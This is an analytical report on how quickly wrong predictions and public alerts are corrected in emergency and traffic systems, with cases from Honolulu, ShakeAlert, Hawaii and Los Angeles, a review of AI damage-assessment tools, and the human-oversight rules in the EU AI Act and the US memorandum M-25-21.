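The Interstate 24 policy warns drivers of queues without forecasting traffic half an hour ahead. A driver at 60 mph reaches the next gantry in 30 seconds, and a queue that exists now will almost certainly still exist then. If the end of the queue moves backwards at 12 mph, it takes two and a half minutes to pass from one gantry to the next. The system can update the signs every 30 seconds, so it has five chances to respond in that time, and it can replace a wrong limit at the next update.

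Raghavan, Ramirez-Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable*, estimated how much it matters to update speed limits quickly. They built a traffic model of 3.5 miles of Interstate 24 from camera data for ten weekdays in 2022, before the signs existed, and used receding-horizon control to find the best possible limits. On one morning, ideal limits could have removed 65% of the delay. This fell to 61% if each limit had to stay in place for one minute, and to 40% if it had to stay for two. Part of that drop may come from a change in how far ahead the controller planned, which the researchers varied along with how long it held each limit.

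These are upper limits on what the real signs could achieve, because the model assumes that every driver obeys and that the controller knows exactly how much traffic is coming. Gu and Han found that compliance on the real road was lowest in the fast lane. The ideal controller also slows drivers well before a bottleneck to keep too many from arriving at once. The real signs mostly cannot do this, because the Tennessee control centre requires limits close to the actual speed of traffic so that it can explain them to drivers. A Dutch system did use speed limits to break up stop-and-go waves, calculating the limits from traffic theory instead of with AI. It cleared nearly 80% of the waves when it was active on a nine-mile stretch of motorway.

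Even perfect control can't prevent congestion when too many vehicles are already on their way to a bottleneck. Raghavan and colleagues simulated a road that narrows from four lanes to two. At a peak of 5,500 vehicles an hour, ideal speed limits kept the narrow part flowing and cut the delay by 54%. At 6,250 an hour, the limits only postponed the breakdown by about 20 minutes and cut the delay by 28%. For two real mornings with almost the same total travel time, 35% of the delay was avoidable on one and 86% on the other. To keep vehicles away from the bottleneck, an agency would need a forecast early enough for people to take another route or leave at another time.

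Reacting to traffic conditions is also too slow to prevent the first crash or warn the drivers just behind it. A driver half a mile back at 70 mph arrives in 26 seconds, possibly before the next update reaches the signs. On 31 January 2024, while the old rules were still in use, a driver changing lanes caused a crash at 5:45 a.m. Traffic was still moving freely, so the signs showed no warning. The signs displayed lower limits as the queue grew, but at 6:20 another vehicle crashed into the back of the queue, a mile and a half from the first crash.

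The signs had worked as designed, and a faster program would not have prevented either crash. To warn drivers before the first crash, the system would have to predict where one is likely, for example from rain or heavy merging traffic. Castro and Barbour want future versions to have better weather data, among other improvements.

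## Incident reports: how long wrong predictions and alerts took to correct

The speed signs on Interstate 24 responded to a sudden slowdown in less than a minute on average. In Honolulu in March 2026, the city advised people to leave more than seven hours after the first clear sign that a rain forecast was wrong. Reporters, auditors and investigators have reconstructed that night and several other failures, and their accounts often show when evidence of a problem existed, when someone recognised it, and when the public heard about it.

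### The Honolulu flood

On 19 March 2026, human forecasters at the National Weather Service expected light rain on Oʻahu, Honolulu's island. One of their reports that afternoon predicted about a quarter of an inch, and the mayor said he had heard two to three inches that evening. About ten inches then fell in three hours, according to *Flying Blind* (2026), a reconstruction of the night by the local news site Civil Beat. The forecasters had warned of "atypically high uncertainty for such a short lead time". A radar that would have helped them see where the rain was falling had been out of service since 12 March.

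The best evidence against the forecast came from a gauge on Kaukonahua Stream at Otake Camp, a small neighbourhood on the island's North Shore. A rise in the water level there is an early sign of flooding in the nearby town of Waialua.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:25 p.m. | The stream has risen two feet in two hours |
| 10:00 p.m. | The city opens its emergency operations centre |
| 10:40 p.m. | The stream is at 23 feet and rising about a foot an hour |
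| 10:57 p.m. | The city sends a flash flood warning for the northern half of the island |
| 11:40 p.m. | The stream reaches 28 feet, its flood level |
| 11:50 p.m. | The stream is at 29.3 feet |
| 12:30 a.m. | Waialua Beach Road is flooding |
| 1:00 a.m. | Water blocks emergency vehicles, and the gauge sends its last reading, 34.93 feet |
| 2:22 a.m. | Officials have just begun to discuss an evacuation |
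| 3:42 a.m. | The city advises residents to leave if they can |
| 5:35 a.m. | The city orders an evacuation |

Residents had been wading through chest-deep water by the time of the order, according to WTOP News' *Honolulu Council Criticizes Slow City Response To North Shore Flooding* (2026). The mayor said nobody died.

Nobody at the city's emergency department saw the rise at 8:25 p.m. Its director, Randal Collins, told the city council that his staff were off duty, that the gauges do not alert anyone automatically and that no emergency operator had called. This explains the first hour and a half, but from 10 p.m. the centre was fully staffed and officials were following the gauge. A week earlier they had evacuated Otake Camp when the stream reached 29 feet. This time it passed that level at about 11:50 p.m., and they did not discuss an evacuation until two and a half hours later.

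Collins gave Civil Beat two reasons. Otake Camp floods often, so high water there did not seem alarming, and officials were more worried about a 120-year-old dam upstream whose failure could have killed thousands. Once officials discussed an evacuation, they waited another 80 minutes because they feared sending people into floodwater in the dark. That fear was reasonable at 2:22 a.m., but it would have been less reasonable before the roads flooded.

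The forecasters corrected their prediction much sooner than the city changed its plans. At 11:39 p.m. they sent a phone alert warning of life-threatening flash flooding, four hours before the city advised anyone to leave. The National Weather Service later found that the heaviest rain fell between 1 and 3 a.m., on ground that earlier storms had saturated. The stream had therefore passed the previous week's evacuation level at least an hour before the heaviest rain.

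### Setting a trigger for the stream

A fixed rule to evacuate at 29 feet would have triggered an order at 11:50 p.m. that night, only 40 minutes before Waialua Beach Road was flooding and 70 minutes before emergency vehicles could no longer get through. Many of the roughly 5,500 people in the evacuation zone would have been asleep.

Projecting the stream's rise would not have given much more time. At 10:40 p.m. the stream was five feet below flood level and rising about a foot an hour. At that rate it would have flooded at 3:40 a.m., but it reached flood level at 11:40 p.m.

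The stream had risen two feet by 8:25 p.m., about four hours before the road flooded, so a trigger based on that rise could have helped. But one night's record isn't enough to tell how often the stream rises that fast and then falls again. If it did so 20 times a year and flooded on two of those occasions, evacuating every time would mean 18 false alarms a year, and residents would soon stop leaving. Phoning an off-duty officer takes very little effort, so the city could respond to the early rise by opening its centre and preparing shelters, and order an evacuation only if the stream reached a higher level or the forecasters issued a new warning.

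A gauge trigger also needs a rule for missing data. The Otake Camp gauge stopped sending readings at 1 a.m., when the water was highest. If a gauge stops reporting during heavy rain, the system should treat that as a reason to check, because the flood may have damaged the equipment. Hawaiʻi DLNR's *Public Urged to Monitor Real-Time Stream Conditions as Storm Approaches Hawaiʻi* (2026) says the state's gauges typically update every 15 minutes and advises people not to base safety decisions on them alone.

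Residents could have supplied evidence that did not depend on the radar or the gauge. At about 9 p.m. Wendell Toki, who lived beside the stream, noticed that the bucket he used to measure rain was already full and that water was rushing behind his house. By 1 a.m. neighbours on Waialua Beach Road were phoning each other about water in their homes. A city could use such reports as a check by giving residents beside its gauges a phone number that is answered at night.

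On 10 April the city ordered Otake Camp to evacuate again, this time in the afternoon and with free buses. Civil Beat (2026) reported that the stream peaked at about 7.7 feet, stayed several feet below its banks and was falling by 4 p.m. The city lifted the order that evening. The article seems to use a different zero point from the March article, because it puts the 20 March peak at just over 20 feet instead of 35. On the April scale, the stream had reached more than 13 feet during the 13 March evacuation, so the city was now acting at a level more than five feet lower. One false alarm does not show that the city was too cautious, especially when the ground was saturated. But this was the neighbourhood's fourth evacuation order in two months, and each unnecessary one may make residents less willing to leave.

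Collins has asked for eight more positions in a department of 15. The city has $1 million in federal money to develop AI software that would detect emergencies using data from rain gauges, stream gauges and traffic cameras, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *City urged to improve stream maintenance and emergency monitoring* (2026). AI may help to combine these sources, but a simple alarm on the existing gauge would have detected the 8:25 p.m. rise. Neither would have shortened the hours that officials spent in a staffed room with the readings in front of them. To act sooner, they would have needed to agree in advance on which water level or warning would make them act. Honolulu's managing director, Mike Formby, told the council that he stands by the city's existing criteria.

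### Waiting for certainty

Formby also said that officials hesitate to order an evacuation because they know others will call it premature. Da Costa found a similar problem in Luxembourg, where the floods of July 2021 were the country's most damaging disaster on record. Forecasts based on repeated computer simulations of the weather had signalled the danger in advance. But the information passed through several layers of officials, who often noted early signals without acting on them until conditions crossed a formal threshold.

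Forecasts are least certain far ahead, when there is most time to act, so a rule that requires near certainty will usually give a late warning, even when the forecast is good. The remedy in Honolulu was to notice that the forecast was wrong. Luxembourg's forecast was right, so the remedy there was to act on it, for instance by setting the first threshold at a modest probability and attaching a cheap measure to it. Da Costa argues that earlier action would have greatly reduced the damage, which is plausible, though nobody can measure how much it would have prevented.

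Officials can also lose time confirming an event that has already begun. In January 2025, the Eaton fire killed 19 people in and around Altadena, in Los Angeles County. A December 2026 state audit found that the county fire department in one case took more than 40 minutes to confirm where the fire was. Residents of that area received an evacuation order on their phones more than an hour after the department learned of a possible threat (*More failures found in L.A.’s response to 2025 fires, per state auditors*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). In nine zones of west Altadena, the order came only when the fire was within half a mile or already burning there.

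The rest of the hour probably went on preparing and sending the order. According to the Associated Press (2025), an independent review found that this took 20 to 30 minutes during the fires, compared with 30 to 60 minutes under an older system. The newer alerting program was faster, but it could not shorten the 40 minutes before anyone asked for an alert. Los Angeles County (2025) acknowledged in its summary that the review called staffing at its emergency office "fundamentally inadequate".

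A deadline on confirmation could limit this delay. If crews cannot confirm a reported fire within, say, ten minutes, the county would tell residents to get ready to leave, without waiting for an officer's approval, though an officer could still stop the message. Some of these messages would be unnecessary, but packing a car is much easier on a household than fleeing at the last moment.

The audit also describes a case of under-reliance. Human forecasters had correctly warned of extreme fire weather for 7 January, but the Los Angeles city fire department left 28 available engines unstaffed before the Palisades fire began. The department said that it was worried about cost and had not followed its written staffing criteria.

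### An earthquake that did not happen

On 4 December 2025, phones as far away as San Francisco received an alert to drop, cover and hold on because of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened. The automated ShakeAlert system had misread signals from five seismometers. According to the preliminary findings in USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres produced false readings from three of the stations, the fourth instrument was broken, and the fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise.

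The software has safeguards against such signals, but it failed to discard the bad data, according to a scientist who works on the system (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*). Operators then disconnected some Nevada stations while they investigated.

Three of the five sensors that agreed shared a fault, so their agreement was weaker evidence than five independent signals would have been. Suppose that each of five stations has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving a false signal at any given moment. If the stations are independent, the chance that all five do so together is one in 10¹⁵. If three of them depend on one link, which also has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, only three things have to go wrong at once, and the chance is one in a billion, a million times higher. A designer should therefore require that a false alert take a minimum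 number of separate faults, instead of requiring a minimum number of sensors to agree.

The public accounts do not give the number of minutes the USGS took to cancel the warning. Graff reports that the earthquake disappeared from the USGS website "moments later", and KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* reports that the agency "quickly canceled" the warning and posted a statement that there had been no earthquake. The Berkeley laboratory that developed the MyShake phone app posted its own correction at 9:55 a.m. By then at least one television station had reported the earthquake as real.

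No correction could have arrived before people reacted, because people are meant to take cover within seconds of an earthquake alert. Preventing a false alert therefore matters more here than retracting one, but each extra check uses up warning time. Places far from the epicentre have more time to spare. San Francisco is roughly 200 miles from the supposed epicentre, and strong shaking travels at about two miles a second, so it would have taken well over a minute to arrive. The system could send alerts near the epicentre at once, since a town ten miles away would lose all its warning time if it had to wait ten seconds. It could hold distant alerts for those ten seconds to see whether other stations also detect the earthquake, which would use about a tenth of San Francisco's warning time.

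ShakeAlert's record also makes this failure look less serious than the others. According to KQED, the system had delivered more than 170 real alerts since 2019, and this was the first for an earthquake that never happened. Taking cover for a minute is little trouble, so by the cost–loss rule it would still be worth doing even if false alerts became several times more common.

### Cancelling an alert and correcting it

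Hawaii's missile alert of 13 January 2018 shows how long a correction can take after everyone responsible knows that one is needed. A worker at the state's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent an alert telling the whole state to take shelter, according to FCC staff remarks reprinted by Hawai'i Free Press. No automated prediction was involved. On 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County officials prepared an evacuation message for the neighbourhoods near the Kenneth fire, but a software failure sent it to nearly 10 million people.

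| | Hawaii, 2018 | Los Angeles County, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | A person | Alerting software |
| Alert sent | 8:07 a.m. | 3:56 p.m. |
| Response begins | 8:10 a.m., when staff start to cancel | Within 2 minutes 47 seconds, when staff have cancelled |
| Official correction on phones | 8:45 a.m. | About 20 minutes later |

The Hawaii times come from the Congressional Research Service (2018). Agency staff recognised the mistake when the alert reached their phones, and 35 of the 38 minutes passed after that. A member of Congress, Tulsi Gabbard, checked with the Hawaii National Guard and posted a correction on Twitter at 8:19 a.m., one minute before the agency did. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* counts the agency's post as the first authoritative announcement, 13 minutes after the alert. People who did not see it waited another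 25 minutes for the correction on their phones.

Hawaii's emergency management agency had a prepared missile warning but no prepared message to retract it. The state's own review attributed both the false alert and the slow correction to weak management controls, poor software design and human factors, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee on behalf of the FCC that the delay had worsened the panic.

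Los Angeles County cancelled its alert much faster, but cancelling only stops an alert from reaching more phones. People who had already read it had to wait for the corrected message. According to the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (2025), the map of the target area never reached the federal alert channel, probably because of a network disruption, and the software did not warn the sender that it was missing. In a letter to Garcia, Los Angeles County (2025) wrote that staff saw no sign of trouble on their screens until the alert was public.

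The software now warns anyone about to send a county-wide alert. The check is sensible because real county-wide alerts are rare and the warning takes only seconds to answer. It would be safer still if the software showed the sender the area that the federal channel had received, since the sender's screen had looked correct.

A cancelled alert can also return. For days afterwards, some phones in the county received messages that were no longer active. In its letter, the county attributed these echoes to phone towers that had lost power and come back. Garcia rejected that explanation in a report published six weeks later and blamed network overload, long alert durations and messages without unique identifiers. Whichever explanation is right, the county now writes the date and time into each message, which lets people recognise an old one.

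An agency can prepare for false alerts by writing a correction for every alert it might send. The correction should go to the same area through the same channels, and the person who sent the alert should be able to send it without a superior's approval. Its wording needs care, as officials in Honolulu learned on the morning after the flood. Shortly before 8:30 a.m. on 20 March, phones received a warning that the dam above the North Shore had failed. Officials clarified 30 minutes later that it had not, but the National Guard had already begun to evacuate a shelter. The city moved 186 people and 45 dogs to higher ground, according to Civil Beat's *‘Catastrophic’ North Shore Flooding Prompts Evacuation, Alerts* (2026).

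The dam was still in danger, so sending only "false alarm" would also have been a mistake. In Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *City worker speaks up at a North Shore meeting* (2026), Kathleen Pahinui, who chairs the North Shore's neighbourhood board, complained of one alert that the dam was failing and another that all was well but the dam might still fail. A prepared text could have told people what had changed and what they should still do: "The dam has not failed. It could still fail. Stay out of the evacuation zone."

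### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights, and some of Waymo's AI-driven robotaxis stopped in the street. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that this is right. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for help at once that the requests piled up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo did not say how long these delays lasted.

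In this case the AI's prediction may well have been correct. The fallback failed because it relied on a person being free. Such a queue can grow quickly. If remote staff can answer 30 requests a minute and a power cut doubles the cars' requests from the usual 20 a minute to 40, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes ten minutes to reach someone. Even if requests then return to normal, the staff need another half hour to clear the queue.

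The number of staff needed on an ordinary day is therefore a poor guide, because a single cause can leave every car needing help at once. Waymo could keep more people on call, but it would need a great many for a rare event. Instead, it chose to send the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests. This prevents a queue but also removes a human check, so it is a good choice only if the cars' own decisions at dark junctions have proved reliable. One way to find out would be to compare those decisions with the answers remote workers gave to earlier requests. A waiting car also needs a safer default than stopping in a traffic lane, such as pulling over where there is room.

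### A chatbot's hurricane map

After Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast in 2026, Grist reported that a county emergency manager in Alabama had published an inaccurate graphic, made with an AI chatbot, showing where a "sting jet" might threaten the coast. Sting jets are narrow bands of violent wind that meteorologists associate with storms outside the tropics. A meteorologist noticed the problem and telephoned Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama. Grist does not report when the manager published the graphic, whether he withdrew it or how many people saw it, so readers cannot tell how long any correction took.

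The human in the loop was the manager who asked for the graphic and decided to publish it. He wanted people to take the risk seriously, and the chatbot gave him what he had asked for. The useful check before publication would have come from someone else, such as the meteorologist who spotted the error. Most emergency agencies do not allow staff to use generative AI, according to Grist, though the experts it interviewed believe that many staff use it anyway. A ban that people ignore may make checking harder, because employees who break it have a reason not to ask a colleague to look at the result.

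Chatbots could be more useful for writing alerts than for forecasting. Grist supplied a real flood alert from New Mexico, and the disaster researcher Jeannette Sutton asked an AI model made for emergency managers to revise it. The original told people to evacuate but didn't name the place or the sender. The revision named the county, told people not to walk or drive through floodwater, and left marked blanks for the location and the evacuation area, which someone who knows the facts can fill in within seconds. An agency could use such a model to prepare corrections in advance, when there is time to check every word.

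### Where the time went

| Case | Who or what made the prediction or alert | Where most of the known delay arose | A change that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honolulu flood | Human forecasters | Deciding to evacuate | Triggers agreed in advance |
| Luxembourg floods | Physical simulations (broadly right) | Waiting for a formal threshold | Cheap action at a lower probability |
| Eaton fire | People who reported a threat (right) | Confirming the fire's location | A deadline for confirmation |
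| ShakeAlert | Automated seismic software | Not published | Sensors that do not share a fault |
| Hawaii missile alert | A person | Correcting a known error | A prepared retraction |
| Los Angeles County alert | People, then faulty software | Sending the corrected message | A check of the area before sending |
| San Francisco robotaxis | AI driving system | Waiting for remote staff | Fewer requests, or more staff on call |
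| Hurricane Isaias graphic | AI chatbot | Not published | Review by a meteorologist |

Officials recognised the two false phone alerts within about three minutes, because their own phones rang or the public could see the mistake. In Honolulu and Altadena, where warnings were missing, people had to notice the danger without an alert, and the delays ran to an hour or more. An agency that designs its checks around the false alarms it remembers will neglect missing warnings, which take longest to correct. It helps to check at fixed times during a storm which places have had no warning and what the nearest gauge or camera shows.

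Better prediction would have shortened few of these delays. A working radar might have improved the forecast in Honolulu, but the corrected forecast and the stream readings were available hours before the city acted. In the Hawaii case, the agency knew after three minutes that the alert was false.

All these cases became known because something went wrong, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often such systems and procedures work. Nobody writes an audit when a fire department takes 40 minutes to confirm a report, finds nothing and spares a town an unnecessary evacuation. Hindsight also makes some signals look clearer than they were. A reader who knows about the flood sees the 8:25 p.m. rise as a warning, but to an officer on duty it would have been one rising stream among many. Much of the evidence also comes from parties with an interest in how the cases are judged, including the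 officials who made the decisions, the politicians who criticised them and the company that owned the cars.

ShakeAlert's failure can be compared with a published count of its successes. Honolulu could produce a similar count for its stream by applying the two-foot-rise threshold to past readings from Otake Camp, as Dotson and Peters did with their alarm rule for Beaver Creek. The city would then learn how many times a year the threshold would trigger a phone alert to an off-duty officer.

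## Surveys, reviews and rules: what agencies use and what the law requires

Tennessee keeps unusually detailed records of its speed signs, but researchers mostly have to ask staff at other agencies how they use AI predictions. Staff describe what they expect to do, which may differ from what they do during an emergency.

### Half right within a day

After a hurricane, emergency managers need to know which buildings are damaged and which roads are open. Specialists can take days to assess this from aerial photographs. CLARKE, an AI system from Texas A&M University, labels the damage in drone images within minutes. Thomas Manzini, one of its developers, ran tabletop exercises with emergency managers in Florida, in which they talked through an imaginary disaster. *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data*, an article from Data-Smart City Solutions, reports that the managers were willing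 to work with 50% accuracy if the results came within a day. The article does not say how many managers took part or what Manzini asked them.

Their answer makes sense for some decisions. Suppose one house in ten is damaged, and half of the houses the AI flags are damaged. A survey team that visits only flagged houses will find five times as many damaged houses per visit as one that picks houses at random. But "50% accuracy" could also describe a system that misses most of the damage, so an agency needs separate figures for misses and false alarms.

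Errors matter more when the AI plans a route. Manzini and Gottron's *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* reports that managers at the Florida exercises strongly preferred maps that showed the best route into the disaster area. CLARKE's developers compute these routes from its road labels, so a wrong label can send an ambulance to a flooded road or on a detour around an open one.

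*Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-scale exercise on 19 May 2026 in which CLARKE greatly overestimated road damage. Drone teams in Florida and Missouri photographed nine areas where no disaster had happened. CLARKE marked 35.3% of the road length as damaged, but the true figure was about 5%, so at most about one in seven of the kilometres it flagged had any damage. The errors arose mainly because the road maps did not line up with the photographs, though shadows and dark tar also misled the AI.

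CLARKE labeled about 83% of buildings correctly. Manzini and colleagues call this part of the system mature, but only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage, so labeling every building undamaged could have scored up to 90%. The exercise provides little evidence of how well CLARKE finds damage after a real storm. Participants nevertheless said they were satisfied with its output. Manzini and colleagues do not report whether the participants had seen the road errors.

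CLARKE averaged three and a half minutes per area, while uploading the images took about an hour. A specialist then had to check the labels. Manzini and colleagues consider this check essential because the emergency managers usually have no contact with the drone teams or the specialist and would not know if a map was wrong.

*Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) also reports a survey of people who had attended training on the system. Of 91 practitioners from 57 agencies, 21 answered. Nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, 11 said "maybe" and one said no. People who liked the system may have been more likely to reply. During the training, only one audience question was about how the developers had evaluated the model.

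There are few records of actual use. During Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, CLARKE assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, and the research team inspected every result before sending it to emergency managers. The team did not measure whether the results improved the response. Because specialists had already checked the results, these deployments also don't show whether managers would tolerate a map that was half wrong in practice.

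### What ambulance crews say

Ambulance crews worry much more about accuracy. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US emergency medical clinicians in June and July 2025, recruiting them through professional networks, regional associations and referrals from other participants. The interviews lasted 22 to 63 minutes. Twelve of the clinicians were basic-level technicians with an average of 2.4 years' experience, and nine were paramedics with an average of 14.

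| Concern about AI | Clinicians who raised it, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate or invented answers | 19 |
| More mental effort and distraction | 15 |
| Handling of patient data under privacy law | 13 |
| Loss of professional autonomy | 11 |
| Over-reliance and loss of skill | 9 |
| Who is liable for a wrong recommendation | 9 |

These are mostly predictions about tools the clinicians had not used on patients. Nineteen mentioned using AI for education, such as inventing training scenarios, and six for work tasks such as writing reports, but use during treatment was rare. The interviewers asked what an AI assistant should never do, which invites people to list dangers. The counts show which worries are common in this group, but not how often AI would cause the problems.

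The different attitudes in Florida and in the ambulances may both be reasonable, because a manager who sends a survey team to an undamaged street loses an hour, while a paramedic who follows a wrong recommendation may harm a patient. One clinician expected to remain personally liable if the AI chose the wrong protocol.

Crews already deal with unreliable information from people. Nineteen of the 25 described how details change between the caller, the dispatcher and the ambulance. One had answered calls for abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. Clinicians therefore reassess every patient on arrival, which would also help them catch a wrong AI prediction, but only if the dispatcher had sent an ambulance.

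Responders can also learn from experience how far to trust a system. In *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice*, Utkar (2026) describes Australian wildfire teams who compared AI detections with what they found on the ground over several fire seasons and gradually came to trust the system more. Utkar writes for Omdena, which develops such projects, and gives no error rates. He also reports that in crisis forecasting, some areas with little data appeared safer than they were, so analysts began to flag them for closer review.

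### How far researchers have tested these systems

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations*, reviewed work on language models for traffic control, public transport and freight. They searched for publications from January 2023 to August 2026 and sorted 127 entries by the most realistic test that each reported:

| Stage | Entries |
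|---|---|
| Concept only | 3 |
| Working example without a measured comparison | 26 |
| Offline or simulation test | 97 |
| Limited live pilot | 1 |
| Documented routine use | 0 |

The count of zero in routine use covers only language models, so it excludes the system on Interstate 24, which is a different kind of AI. The true number could be higher, because agencies may use language models without publishing anything, and Li and colleagues searched only one index, in English.

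The live pilot tested a model called Traffic-R1 at ten junctions for six weeks, alternating weekly between the model and manual control. In the weekday evening peak, the average queue was about 9% shorter with the model (31.3 versus 34.5). The pilot's report gives no unit for the queues and includes no check that traffic volumes were the same in both sets of weeks. Experts also had to approve the model's routine plans, so the result reflects the combined work of the model and the experts.

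Some offline results show why a control room needs more than a plausible answer. TP-GPT, a program that answers questions from a traffic database, flawlessly answered 80% of 50 test questions, compared with 44% for a general-purpose model. However, its queries could run without an error and still return the wrong answer. Another program produced warnings in the correct technical format but was poor at identifying which lanes were open. Software that checks only the format would pass a warning with the wrong lanes on to drivers.

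Medical research has a similar shortage of field tests. In *AI in Disaster Medicine*, Peralta, Msheik and colleagues (2026) reviewed 168 studies found in searches up to 31 January 2026. Thirteen tested a system on outside data, and two tested one in real conditions as events unfolded. The review covered only English-language publications.

In *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, Domfeh and Dancy (2025) reviewed 51 studies of how people and AI work together in disasters. They set out to exclude purely theoretical work, but describe several of the papers they included as mainly conceptual. They too call for tests in real conditions.

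### Where the European academies advise against AI

A working group of eight experts prepared SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025) for the European Commission in less than six months. SAPEA, which represents Europe's academies of science, concludes that AI does best at well-defined tasks with plenty of data, such as flood warning and finding damage in satellite images. It advises against relying on AI in four situations:

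- Decisions that require a moral trade-off, such as whom to rescue first.
- Decisions that depend on local knowledge missing from the data.
- Crises with no precedent in the training data.
- Work that depends on trust between people, such as coordination between countries.

The third piece of advice is sensible but hard to follow, because an agency may not recognise that a situation is new to its AI. CLARKE's developers trained it on disaster images in which every surveyed area had some damage, so a row of intact streets was unusual for it. The advice is also too broad for weather, since AI ensembles predicted the record heat of 2022 better than a physical simulation did.

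SAPEA found no evidence yet on how much human control different crisis tasks need. It also says many of the AI tools used or trialled in crises do not yet fully meet European legal standards. Among other gaps, developers often fail to monitor a tool after launch, and agencies do not consistently test under stress whether a person can oversee it.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

Those standards come from the EU's AI Act, which places most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that evaluates emergency calls or sets priorities for sending ambulances, police or firefighters, so an alert system like the one in the Copenhagen trial would probably qualify. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act also lists AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

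According to SAPEA, the list includes general disaster warning tools only if they directly affect the dispatch of emergency services or involve public benefits. The river town's flood model could therefore fall outside the high-risk duties, even though an error by the model could endanger more people than a faulty traffic light.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance gives examples of high-risk AI, including systems that adjust traffic lights and systems that link live water levels to the management of locks. A program that only analyses traffic flow is not high-risk. Neither is AI that predicts power cuts and warns a grid operator, partly because the operator decides what to do and a wrong warning does not itself cause a power cut.

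That reasoning applies to false alarms but not to misses. An operator who has learned to wait for a warning may fail to act when the system misses a problem. The Commission also argues that the grid has other safeguards, which is a better reason if operators still use them.

In July 2026 the EU narrowed its definition of a safety component. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider, the company that develops or sells it, intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only to improve performance or efficiency do not count. A company that sells adaptive traffic lights to reduce delays might argue that its product is not covered, although the Commission's examples suggest that it is.

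The same amendment postponed the duties for the high-risk uses on the Act's list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The EU attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

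### A person present or a result measured

The Act also requires human oversight, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. A provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, monitor it, notice when it malfunctions, and override or stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 14 does not generally require them to approve each action, so a system that acts by itself can comply if someone is able to step in.

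Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. Article 26 requires the deployer, meaning the agency that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the right training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

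The White House budget office set out comparable rules for US federal agencies in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-21. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, train its operators and provide human oversight. Where practicable, they must also include a fail-safe that limits serious harm. An agency that cannot meet the requirements must stop using the system unless it grants a waiver.

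The memorandum does not bind states, counties or cities, which run most US ambulance dispatch and traffic control. The National Hurricane Center is federal, but its forecasters compare an AI model with several other sources, so it is debatable whether the AI is a principal basis for their warnings.

| Rule | Duty concerning a person | Duty concerning results |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 14 | Someone can understand, override and stop the system | None |
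| EU Article 15 | None | Provider states the accuracy |
| EU Article 26 | Agency assigns trained people with authority | Agency monitors operation and acts on risks |
| EU Article 72 | None | Provider analyses performance throughout use |
| US memorandum | Agency trains operators and provides oversight | Agency tests before use and monitors afterwards |

None of these rules sets a maximum error rate, a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch, or a time limit for correcting a wrong prediction. The Act does give providers a deadline for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, generally 15 days, or two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. By comparison, the stream in Honolulu went from its first clear rise to flooding the road in about four hours.

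### Can people do what the rules ask?

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, thinks such rules expect too much of people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies and argued that most of them assume people can reliably recognise a wrong prediction, an ability that experiments have failed to find. If people can't do this, putting a person in charge does not make a bad system safe. It may do harm, because it makes the system look acceptable and gives the agency someone to blame. The clinician who expected to be liable for the AI's mistake had the same worry about being blamed.

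Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before it adopts a system. The public would then review both. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this approach promising. Johannes Walter, an economics researcher, complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all.

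The experiments only partly support Green. Students often gave in to wrong advice, but trauma clinicians who had already decided correctly rarely did.

The fault in CLARKE's road labels gives defenders of the rules a good argument. People found it by looking at photographs of intact roads. Earlier tests had used images from disasters, so a review before adoption could easily have missed it. Rules that required only advance evidence would leave nobody to catch errors the evidence did not cover. The Act also adds duties on accuracy and monitoring, so it does not rely on the overseer alone.

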